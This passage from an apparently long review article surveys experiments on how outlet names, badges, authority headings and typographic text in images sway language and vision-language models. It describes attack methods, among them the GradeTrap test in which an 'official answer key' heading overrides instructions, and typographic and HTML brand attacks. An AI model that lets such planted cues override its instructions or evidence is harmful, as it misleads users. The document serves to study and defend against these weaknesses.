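These preferences are reasonable up to a point, because the two versions were equally plausible and the source was the only other information available. The experiment shows that a source can break such a tie, but not that it can outweigh evidence.

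When one social media user's table appeared twice, all the models switched from the government's version to the user's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Two different users with a table each had about the same effect, 34 points. But when Schuster and colleagues named two users above a single table, which gave the same support without repeating the text, the shift was only 6 points. The models seem to respond more to how often they see a statement than to how many sources support it, which could help forgers who spread many copies of one story.

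Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, changing only the supposed author. With no author given, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, about 6 points, but its agreement fell by 24 points on international politics. In one case, its agreement with a statement in favor of Taiwanese independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, which has no bearing on whether the statement is right. Source labels usually changed the models' verdicts only slightly, but they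 could reverse them on a sensitive topic.

Source preferences also affect which articles a model selects for its users. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve text models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models in particular kept choosing the same outlets. This test shows that a preference exists but not how strong it is, because even a slight preference can decide every choice between otherwise equal stories.

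Khan and colleagues' second test used real articles that differed in content. For each of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news, each model had to pick one of three articles. When they swapped the outlets' names between articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably toward the articles that now had the favored names. Most of the larger models would choose a right-leaning article if it appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The apparent preference for left-leaning articles was therefore partly a preference for certain outlets. Smaller models showed little preference, and telling the models not to favor any source did little to change their choices.

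Both studies with invented or swapped sources also asked models directly which sources they rated higher, much as Liao and Cao did, but the answers did not always match how the models used the sources. Khan and colleagues found much stronger preferences when they asked directly than when the models chose between articles. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with actual choices for 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types, and in 38 of them the two were opposite. A large gap between how a model rates two outlets when asked directly may therefore overstate how much their names affect the way it handles actual news.

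### How well do models know the outlets?

Relying on an outlet's name helps only if the model rates the outlet's credibility accurately. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tested this with nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models received the web domains of 7,523 news sites, without any articles, and had to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1 or answer that they didn't recognize it.

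All nine models gave Reuters more than 0.9, but only 41% of the sites got a rating from every model. Within each family, the larger models declined to rate more sites and the smaller ones made more errors. On the sites that every model rated, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts, well below the 0.88 in Liao and Cao's experiment. The two studies used different models, but a likely reason for the gap is that eight famous outlets from the two ends of the scale are much easier to rank than thousands of ordinary ones. The models' high agreement also makes a second model a poor check on the first, since both may make the same mistake.

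Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, found the same weakness with outlets of medium credibility. They gave three models the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check more than 90% of the time on sites it rates as high or low credibility. Of the medium-credibility sites, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable, Llama 3.1 66% and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half.

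Yang and Menczer also report a liberal bias in all nine models, and the models in Loru and colleagues' study wrongly called reliable right-leaning sites unreliable much more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. If a model lets an outlet's name outweigh the article, such errors affect how it judges every story the outlet publishes.

### Chyrons and counterfeit news branding

Researchers have studied television branding much less than newspaper names. No published experiment appears to have added, removed or swapped a chyron while keeping the rest of the picture the same, so it is unknown how much a chyron alone sways a model.

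The closest work is *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of fake documents and screenshots made with an image generator. One hundred of them imitate news media, including newspaper pages, news apps and television chyrons. The researchers asked 15 vision-language models whether each image was AI-generated. On average, the models identified only 27.5% of the fake news images as AI-generated. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 52% and GPT-5.4 only 11%. Llama-3.2-11B identified the most, 68%, but it also called about 80% of real images AI-generated.

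When the models wrongly accepted a fake of any kind, 66% of their explanations mentioned its structured layout. This suggests that they took a professional look as a sign of authenticity, but Yang and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its answer. They did not test the same images with the branding removed, and they recommend such edits for future work. The models may instead have failed because the generator left few visible flaws. A model that fails to recognize an image as AI-generated might still doubt the claim in it.

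Forgers already make wide use of news outlets' branding. During the 2026 Winter Olympics, at least 35 fake videos imitated news outlets, research bodies and government organizations, according to an analysis reported in *Fake Euronews videos used in large Milan Cortina Olympics disinformation campaign* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026). One of the most widely circulated was a doctored report from the Canadian broadcaster CBC that used AI to imitate a real reporter's voice. It had more than a million views before CBC confirmed that it was fake. Some of the videos mixed true and false claims. One began with the real disqualification of a Ukrainian athlete, then added a false story about Ukrainian fans vandalizing Milan. A model that checked only the first part would find that part confirmed.

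Fake videos can also carry the logos of groups that expose forgeries. A director at Bellingcat, one such group, told CTV News Channel in June 2026 that its logo had appeared in a wave of fake videos about Volodymyr Zelenskyy (CP24, 2026). In November, a video labeled "UNN", the initials of a Ukrainian news agency, supposedly showed the damaged Kerch Strait Bridge. Lead Stories' *FAKE UNN Video of Kerch Strait Bridge Is NOT Real Footage* (2026) reports that three detection tools found AI-generated content in it.

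Scammers also imitate news outlets to promote fraudulent investments. Researchers at the security firm CTM360 counted more than 17,000 of these websites, which copied outlets such as CNN, the BBC and CNBC, according to The Record's *Fake CNN and BBC sites used to push investment scams*. Their articles falsely linked national leaders and central bank governors to the schemes.

In all these cases, a trusted name appears above false content. The cases resemble the pages on which Liao and Cao's main model still answered "Yes", but their poorly sourced articles did not contain false claims, and their domain test used only real addresses. Forgers often use an address that only looks right. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) describes how the Russian operation Doppelgänger used foxnews.cx for a fake Fox News article. The site's home page was blank or showed an error, but the full link led to the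 article, which also linked to the real Fox News website.

Text models can confuse similar web addresses even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Five of the nine models in Yang and Menczer's study mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. Models can also fail to recognize a genuine source under another name. In Khan and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when shown its name, but only 53% of the time when shown its X handle, @apfactcheck.

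## Do badges, official headings and document layout sway a model?

Badges and official headings can sway a model even without a famous name. A model can learn an outlet's reputation in training, but a heading such as "official answer key" only claims a role, and anyone can type it. In one experiment, that heading made three commercial models switch their answers about 20 percentage points more often than a neutral heading did, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore it. Shopping agents also favor products that carry a store's endorsement. The evidence on bylines, quoted experts and page layout is more mixed.

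### An official answer key

*GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026) tested whether models change their answer to a question when the image attributes a different answer to an authority. The 60 questions, written with the help of a language model, describe practical trade-offs in 11 fields. Each has two short, defensible answers, so the experiment measures switching rather than accuracy.

Each model first answered every question five times from an image that showed only the question. If at least four of the five responses supported the same answer, Dessai treated that answer as the model's baseline and the other as the conflicting answer. This left 53 questions for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 56 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 45 shared by all three.

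The models then received the same question with their baseline answer filled in as a student's response and the conflicting answer on a card. Only the card's heading changed between versions of the image, labelling the conflicting answer as an alternative answer, a peer review, a teacher review or the official answer key. The prompt included instructions to solve the question independently and ignore all such annotations, including any official answer key. Each model received each version three times, always in a new chat.

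The first row below shows how often the models gave the conflicting answer under the neutral heading, and the other rows show the change in percentage points under each of the other headings:

| Heading | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | All three, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative answer | 8.8% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Peer review | −2.5 | +1.2 | +4.5 | +1.7 |
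| Teacher review | +10.7 | +1.2 | +6.4 | +6.9 |
| Official answer key | +23.3 | +6.0 | +23.1 | +19.5 |

On the shared questions, the 95% confidence interval is 13.6 to 25.7 points for the effect of the official key and 3.2 to 11.1 points for the teacher's review. The effect of a peer's review could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna was the least affected, even on the 45 shared questions, where it gave the official key's answer 9% of the time, compared with 31% for Gemini and 35% for Claude.

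The models weren't simply repeating any answer they found in the image. When the conflicting answer appeared as the student's response, with no card, they gave it 5.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% when the student's response matched their baseline, a difference that could be chance.

Following an answer key is often sensible, because when a question has two defensible answers, the key is good evidence of which one the question's author wants. The switching is a failure here because the models were told to ignore the key. Every trial included that instruction, so the experiment can't show how strongly the models would have followed the key without it. The models' answers were also easy to sway, because neither option was wrong. Dessai tried questions with objectively correct answers on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found cases in which a wrong cue led to a wrong answer, but did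 not measure how common they were.

Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, classified 86% of the responses. A human checked 75 classifications and agreed with 98.5% of those they could judge with reasonable confidence, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain an effect of almost 20 points. A more important limit is that Dessai changed only the words of the heading, so the results don't show how models respond to crests, stamps or letterheads. The test also had no text-only version, so the models may have responded just as they would to the same words in a prompt.

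### "Overall Pick" and other shopping badges

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a 2025 study by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, compared images with text in an experiment on shopping agents. The researchers built a mock online store called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator) to measure what influences an agent's purchases. Each page showed eight products of the same kind, such as toothpastes. For each kind of product, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and varying their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also assigned three tags at random: "Overall Pick", "Sponsored" and a warning that only a few items remained. Because better products were no more likely to get a tag, the tags must have caused any consistent difference in how often agents chose tagged and untagged products.

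The researchers analyzed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice between several options. It gives each product a utility, which is a sum of contributions from its position, tags, price, rating, reviews and other qualities. The probability of choosing product i from the eight on the page is:

P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈))

A tag adds its coefficient to the product's utility, which multiplies the odds of the model choosing that product by the exponential of the coefficient. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag had a coefficient of 1.060, so it multiplied the odds by exp(1.060), or about 2.89. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The tag raises those odds to 0.321, which is a probability of 0.321 / 1.321, or 24.3%.

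| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" coefficient | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| Chance with "Overall Pick" (10% without) | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance with "Sponsored" (10% without) | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price rise that would cancel out "Overall Pick" | 92% | 65% | 138% |

The last row of the table shows the effect of the endorsement. A seller whose product got the tag could almost double its price, and Claude Sonnet 4 would still be as likely to choose it as before. But for Claude, the tag helped only as much as adding about 0.2 points to the product's customer rating, and for GPT-4.1, about 0.1. For both models, moving a product from the bottom row of products to the top row helped it more than the tag did.

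The tags carried no information about quality in this experiment, but the agents couldn't have known that. On a real shopping site, the platform may assign the tag using sales or returns data that the page doesn't show, and an agent would then have reason to give it some weight. If the platform uses only the ratings and prices already on the page, an agent that also gives weight to the tag counts the same evidence twice. The experiment measures only the tag's effect on the agents, so it can't show how much weight they should give it.

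The agents seem to respond to what a badge means, whatever it looks like. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain text listing, in which the badge was only a data field reading "overall_pick: true", the agents still strongly favored endorsed products and avoided sponsored ones.

### Shopping tests with newer models

Besbes and colleagues later tested newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview) and again reported that a platform endorsement makes the models more likely to choose a product, while a "Sponsored" tag makes them less likely to choose it.

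Customer ratings, a form of crowd endorsement, can have an even larger effect. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 language models in more than 80,000 trials. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points. The models responded to ratings, prices and persuasive nudges far more strongly than people did in comparable studies, even though ratings are often a poor guide to a product's objective quality.

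*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) tested three models from late 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, as supermarket customers viewing images of store shelves. A "SPECIAL" sign multiplied purchases of a product by 1.40, close to the 1.37 to 1.54 that displays produced at two US retailers. But the sign is an advertisement and doesn't endorse the product's quality. The models were also supposed to imitate ordinary shoppers, so the result doesn't show how they would respond if a user asked them to find the best product.

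The same study shows that other features of an image can easily distort such a test. The models identified products by letters placed on the image, and being labeled A multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by up to 8.8. By comparison, the strongest "Overall Pick" effect in ACES, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, multiplied the odds by 6.7. When Kim and colleagues painted the products gray in real shelf photographs, leaving no basis for preferring one, Qwen3.8-Flash still chose the first letter 45% of the time, compared with the 9% expected from an even choice. A test of a badge could therefore give a badly wrong result if the badge always appeared on the option with the same letter.

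More reasoning seems to reduce some of these position effects. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and found that a listing's position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. They suggest that a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its placement when people have an agent search for them. If so, sellers would have more reason to compete for badges and high ratings than for the top of the page.

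### Bylines, quoted authorities and page layout

News pages also have cues that don't depend on the outlet's name. Liao and Cao tested three of them: a named author, an authority cited in the text, and the page's layout. The table gives each cue's Source-Override Index, which is above 1 when the cue outweighs the article's evidence:

| Model | Author | Authority in the text | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
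| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Liao and Cao call all three cues "clean negative controls", meaning that models respond to the outlet's identity and not to everything that looks authoritative. That is fair for the authority cited in the text, which never had more than about a sixth of the evidence's effect, but not for layout. Layout counted for more than the evidence in InternVL3-2B, and for slightly more than the outlet's name (index 0.92) in LLaVA-OV-7B.

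The paper also describes layout as a weakness of small models that vanishes as they grow. The three InternVL3 models support this, since their index falls from 1.12 to 0.21 as size increases. But SmolVLM-2B, one of the two smallest models, had an index of only 0.24, and LLaVA-OV-7B had a much higher index than the Qwen model of the same size. A model's training probably matters as well as its size.

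The index for the author's name showed the opposite pattern in the InternVL3 family, rising from 0.09 to 0.55 with model size. This is possibly because a byline can sway a model only if it recognizes the journalist, and larger models recognize more people, while a tidy layout can have an effect without such knowledge. Liao and Cao report a null effect for the author's name in every model, which is hard to reconcile with an index of 0.55 unless that estimate is very imprecise.

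An effect can also be considerable when the index is well below 1. In a preliminary test, Liao and Cao found that a layout resembling a social media card lowered the credibility score by 2.2 log-odds, dividing the odds of a "Yes" by nine. They also made pages whose style conflicted with a written label in the image. The broadsheet style outweighed the label in all 6 cases, but the tabloid style did so in only 2 of 12. A respectable look was therefore harder to correct with words than a disreputable one, although 18 cases are too few to say by how much.

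### Why the answer key mattered more than a quoted authority

An official answer key changed models' answers, while an authority cited in a news article had almost no effect. This may be because the two experiments gave the models different tasks. Dessai's questions had two defensible answers, and only the annotations in the image could decide between them. Liao and Cao's articles contained evidence of varying quality, and the models had to judge whether the page was a credible news source. An expert quoted in the article bears only indirectly on that question.

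The cues also provide different information. An answer key gives the answer that counts as correct, and a model can repeat it. A quoted authority supports a claim inside the article but doesn't indicate whether the model should answer "Yes" or "No" about the source.

Finally, Dessai counted how often the models switched answers, whereas Liao and Cao compared each cue's effect with that of the evidence. The rise from 5.4% to 24.9% under the official key is about 1.8 units of log-odds. In Liao and Cao's main model, good sourcing raised the score by 3.25 units. Dividing 1.8 by 3.25 gives an index of about 0.5, so an effect as large as the answer key's could have ended up among their negative controls. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different models and Dessai didn't measure logits, but it does show that the two results are compatible.

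### Job titles and medical reports

Real documents often combine several cues, such as a doctor's title and an official report, and their effects don't always add up. Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, tested this with text prompts, without images. In one scenario, two injured people in a disaster need the only sleeping bag. Alex has a stiff hand and Riley has a ringing ear. Some prompts made Alex a surgeon and Riley a nurse, some added that Alex had a medical report, and some did both. Lee ran each version 200 times on six models. Two of them gave these results:

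| Information added | Claude Sonnet 5: Alex / Riley / refused | Llama 3.3 70B: Alex / Riley / refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 161 / 0 / 39 | 198 / 2 / 0 |
| Occupations | 197 / 3 / 0 | 33 / 167 / 0 |
| Medical report | 2 / 4 / 194 | 200 / 0 / 0 |
| Both | 139 / 17 / 44 | 2 / 198 / 0 |

The weight of the medical report depended on whether the prompt also named the occupations. In Llama, the report alone made almost no difference, but when the prompt named the occupations, it moved the remaining choices away from Alex, who held the report. Claude refused in 97% of runs when given the report alone, and adding the occupations restored most of the decisions. Lee calls this dependence on the surrounding cues the authority expectancy effect.

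The interaction between the two cues was statistically significant only in these two models, and in opposite directions. For GPT, Grok and Qwen, the choices between the two people were consistent with the effects of the cues simply adding together. Lee could not fit the analysis to Gemini. The occupations also differed in more than status. A surgeon needs working hands, and a nurse may be more useful in a disaster, so there could be practical reasons for either choice.

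A second scenario avoided part of this problem by giving two people the same eye injury and having each blame the other. When no occupations were given, all six models treated them equally in every run. When one was a surgeon and the other a painter, Grok blamed the painter in 193 of 200 runs, Qwen in 171 and Gemini in 146. Claude almost always still treated them equally, and GPT and Llama always did. Here, too, the occupations may have suggested a story, such as a painter swinging a brush, as well as a difference in status.

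In a third scenario, a professor and a student each claimed that the other had struck first. When the student had a medical report, GPT-5.6 Terra gave protective advice to the student alone in 130 runs. When the professor had the report, it advised both in 196 of 199 valid runs. The person with the report always had a bruised face, and the other always claimed a foot fracture, so Lee can't separate the effect of the report from the effect of the visible injury.

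These results suggest that a seal or letterhead might help its holder in one dispute and make no difference, or even hurt, in another. But the prompts only mentioned a medical report and didn't include a picture of one, so the results don't show how a model would treat such a picture.

### "Authority bias" without a visible authority

Some research uses "authority bias" to mean trust in the user rather than in visual cues. In *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models about the color and position of objects in 2,000 photographs, but made every answer option at least partly wrong. If a model chose one of the options, the researchers repeated the question and asked whether it contained a mistake, then asked again with the instruction "Don't be sycophantic". They counted a model as showing authority bias if it chose a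 flawed option and denied the mistake both times, on the theory that it trusted the user as a student trusts a teacher.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed this pattern in 93% of cases, the 72-billion-parameter version of the same model in 16%, and GPT-4o in 4%. The rate was 13% among 120 students who answered questions about three of the images. Larger models usually had lower rates, but one LLaVA model with 110 billion parameters reached almost 100%.

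A model could also deny the mistake because it had misread the picture. Liu and colleagues link the high rates of some LLaVA models to an image encoder that judges positions poorly, which supports this simpler explanation. They never varied who was asking, and no badge, title or seal appeared in the test. To show that models defer to authority, they would have needed to attribute the same flawed question to both a trusted and an untrusted source. The study shows only that many vision-language models fail to notice a faulty question, although Dessai cites it as evidence that they appeal to authority.

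### Does any picture make news more persuasive?

A screenshot with a logo or badge is also a picture, and a picture may influence a model even without an authority cue. *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 news items, half true and half false, that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had reviewed. Four models read each item with and without its picture and rated how likely a social media user would be to share it.

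Adding the picture raised the sharing rate by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news, in relative terms. Across all items, the probability of sharing rose by about 7 percentage points. The increase for false news was largest in Qwen2-VL (21.2%) and GPT-4o mini (20.1%). Claude 3 Haiku was the least affected, and the only model in which pictures didn't increase sharing significantly more for false news than for true news.

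Plebe and colleagues tested whether receiving any image at all changed a model's behavior. Replacing the picture with a blank one had no significant effect compared with text alone, so the content of the pictures must have mattered. It is less clear which content mattered, because whether a picture mainly showed people made no overall difference, and the researchers did not separate pictures with logos or official marks from the rest.

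The experiment measures sharing, not belief. The models were asked what a fictional user would do, usually someone with a particular personality or background, such as a narcissist or a young Democrat. A model might correctly predict that people share posts with pictures more often, yet not find those posts more believable itself. All four models are also old now.

Even so, the result matters when measuring the effect of a logo by comparing a branded screenshot with plain text. Part of any difference could come from presenting the content as an image rather than from the logo, so both versions need to be images.

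### Verification badges

Nobody seems to have published a test that adds or removes the check mark beside an account's name, so its effect on vision-language models is unknown. The experiments with people are a poor guide because many participants didn't notice the badge. A model's image encoder processes the whole screenshot, including the badge, but a check mark is tiny and may become unreadable if the system shrinks the image first.

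The shopping experiments don't settle the matter either, because "Overall Pick" recommends a product, while a check mark doesn't recommend what an account posts. A model could also have learned the old or the new meaning of X's check mark, since its training data may include descriptions from before and after the badge went on sale.

A badge can also affect what a model reads before the model sees any image. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the post-ranking code that X has released. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a blue check by 4 for people who followed the account and by 2 for those who didn't. The later release no longer shows a fixed multiplier, but the ranking model still uses verification status as an input, with an unknown weight. An AI agent that reads a feed ranked this way could therefore see a different share of posts from paying accounts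 even if it ignores the check mark. Pasting a check mark onto a screenshot wouldn't have this effect, because the ranking depends on the account's status in X's records.

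## How can a word or logo change what a model says a picture shows?

A word or logo in an image can make a vision-language model misidentify what the picture shows. If someone puts a note reading "taxi" beside a clock, some models answer that the picture shows a taxi, which is wrong no matter who wrote the note. Relying too heavily on a source is a different problem. When a model calls an article credible because the page carries the Reuters name, it has read the page correctly, and the only question is how much weight the name deserves.

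Text in a picture rarely makes the strongest models misidentify everyday objects. It affects their answers more when the picture is hard to judge, for example when they have to tell similar cars apart or decide whether a photo is real.

### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

CLIP learned by matching images from the web with their captions, and many of those captions repeat words visible in the image. The caption for a book cover, for instance, often includes the title printed on it. A model can match such a pair by reading the title, without learning what anything else in the picture looks like.

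In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat words shown in their images in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. Text-recognition software found writing in 54.6% of the images. In 61% of the images with writing, the caption repeated at least one word exactly. The images that matched their captions best included posters, book covers, advertisements and screenshots of television shows, so the data also contain a lot of branding.

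To see how much CLIP relied on the writing in images, Lin and colleagues erased it and filled in the gaps. The average match between image and caption, measured with OpenAI's CLIP, fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing random areas of similar size lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. A difference of 0.04 matters on this scale because the makers of LAION-2B, who used OpenAI's CLIP to choose their data, discarded every pair that scored below 0.28. Their selection favored images whose writing matched the caption, and later models learned from that data.

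Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on different parts of LAION-2B. The models trained on captions full of words repeated from the images became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability at other image tasks. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the erasing test, because the researchers changed the training data.

Many vision-language models use encoders of this type. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) name LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL as examples. They trace the confusion to particular attention heads, the parts of the encoder that pass information between regions of the image.

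### From handwritten labels to self-generated attacks

In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects and found that CLIP classified each object as whatever was written on its label, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots. Researchers use the term "typographic attack" for placing misleading words in an image to make a model misidentify what the image shows. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021), a follow-up, found that a label could override both an object's shape and its texture. *QuISE* (2026) reports that in 2022 Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau linked the effect to how CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts.

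Early attacks often used a wrong label chosen at random. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, had models write more convincing ones. They showed four vision-language models photos of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and dishes, and asked them to pick the right name from a list that included the wrong names used in the attacks. The added text sat in white margins above and below the photo, so it couldn't hide anything. The table shows the share of correct answers:

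| Model | No added text | Random wrong label | Wrong label and description written by GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 31.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 14.9% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 9.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 22.4% |
| Average | 52.9% | 36.4% | 19.7% |

The self-generated text lowered average accuracy by 33 percentage points, twice as much as a random label did. GPT-4V mostly withstood the random labels but not the descriptions, which included reasons to believe the wrong name. One description attributed a car's old-fashioned look to the maker's revival of an old design. A description written for a different photo affected GPT-4V about as much as a label alone, so the explanation had to fit the picture to have a greater effect. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell the least, probably because the model is poor at reading text in images, although its accuracy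 also started so low that it had little room to fall.

These questions were hard enough that GPT-4V got more than a quarter of them wrong even with no added text. If a model can't tell two similar aircraft apart, a label naming one of them is useful evidence, because on an ordinary website the label would usually be right.

Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, found that CLIP, too, was harder to mislead when it had recognized an image with high confidence. They tried 579 one-word labels on about 31,000 images that CLIP had classified correctly. Some words misled it far more often than others, and a word worked better when CLIP already rated it as similar to the picture. Such errors can matter in practice, since developers have used CLIP in systems that detect hateful content, fake news and unknown objects on roads.

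### Handwritten notes and newer models

The largest test with real photographs is *SCAM* (Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models; Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,162 photos of objects, each object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The researchers made two copies of every photo, one with the word painted over in the note's own color and one with the handwriting replaced by a computer font. The note stays in place in every version, so any difference in a model's answers must come from the word.

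Vision-language models then had to say whether the picture showed the object or the thing named on the note. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct with the word painted over | Correct with the handwritten word | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
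| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

The only two options are the object and the word on the note, so a wrong answer nearly always means that the model chose the word. Gemma 3 12B did this for almost half the photos and GPT-4o for about 3%. This forced choice probably overstates the danger in ordinary use, because in answer to an open question a model could correctly describe both a clock and a note reading "taxi".

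Larger language models generally did better, but size doesn't guarantee robustness. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, lost 28 points, twice as many as the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that weak image encoders cause much of the problem, but the evidence is mixed. LLaVA uses an OpenAI encoder that loses 65 points when tested alone. Yet when the researchers replaced it with one more robust on SCAM, the model showed no clear gain.

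They also tested 99 CLIP-type models alone, which lost 26 points on average with handwriting and 36 with the computer font. Their results support Lin and colleagues' account of the cause. One network scored 88.7% on the photos with handwritten words after training on a large web collection, but only 71.2% after training on the part of that collection that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as the best matches. Filtering changes a dataset in other ways too, so this comparison can't prove that repeated captions were responsible.

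Newer commercial models still make mistakes on questions harder than telling a clock from a taxi. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) asked models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 whether images were real or fake, after adding a line of text at the top. The height of the letters was only about 6% of the image's shorter side, but the text made the answers substantially less reliable across the model families tested. Random text caused some errors, but a category label or an instruction caused more, so the content of the words mattered as well as the clutter. Real and AI-generated images can look almost the same, so the picture gives a model much less evidence here than in SCAM.

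A person checking an image may read different words in it than a model does. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images that each contain two messages in the same place, one drawn in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read both messages correctly in 96% of the images. Six recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined message in 80% to almost 100% of cases but the shaded one in at most 1%.

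When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the same models read the shaded message at least 94% of the time. So they could read shading, but not when sharper text lay over it. The test covered only reading, not object recognition. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that this limitation may matter for documents with overlapping text, such as stamps and watermarks.

### When the text and the picture disagree

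Text outside a picture can also override it. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten vision-language models an image, a question and a short passage of text next to the image. The passage supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant to the question. A sentence before the passage warned the models that the text might contain errors.

The researchers first recorded what each model answered from the image alone and from the text alone. Where the two answers differed, they checked which one the model gave when it had both. The text preference ratio is the share of answers that followed the text, leaving out answers that matched neither. For everyday questions about photographs, wrong text had these effects:

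| Model | Accuracy with image only | Accuracy with wrong text added | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 86% |

A low ratio doesn't always mean that a model is robust. Qwen2-VL-7B's answers usually matched the image, but its accuracy still fell by 35 points, so some of its errors must have matched neither source.

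One task was to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code, which phishing sites can fill with misleading names. Putting a false brand in the code reduced the accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, from 87% to 41%, but did not affect GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet.

Deng and colleagues call the general pattern "blind faith in text", which seems too strong because using the text often helped. A correct passage raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on the photographs from 79% to 92%. The models also responded somewhat to the strength of the evidence, since they followed the text more often when they were confident about it and unsure about the image. The test doesn't measure how far a model should lean toward the text in each case.

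### How much weight should the picture get?

Psychologists who study perception have a standard for this, called the ideal observer. Suppose that two cues each give an estimate of the same quantity, with independent errors. The best combined estimate is a weighted average in which the more reliable cue counts for more. If σ is the typical size of a cue's error, the image's weight is:

weight of image = (1/σ²(image)) / (1/σ²(image) + 1/σ²(text))

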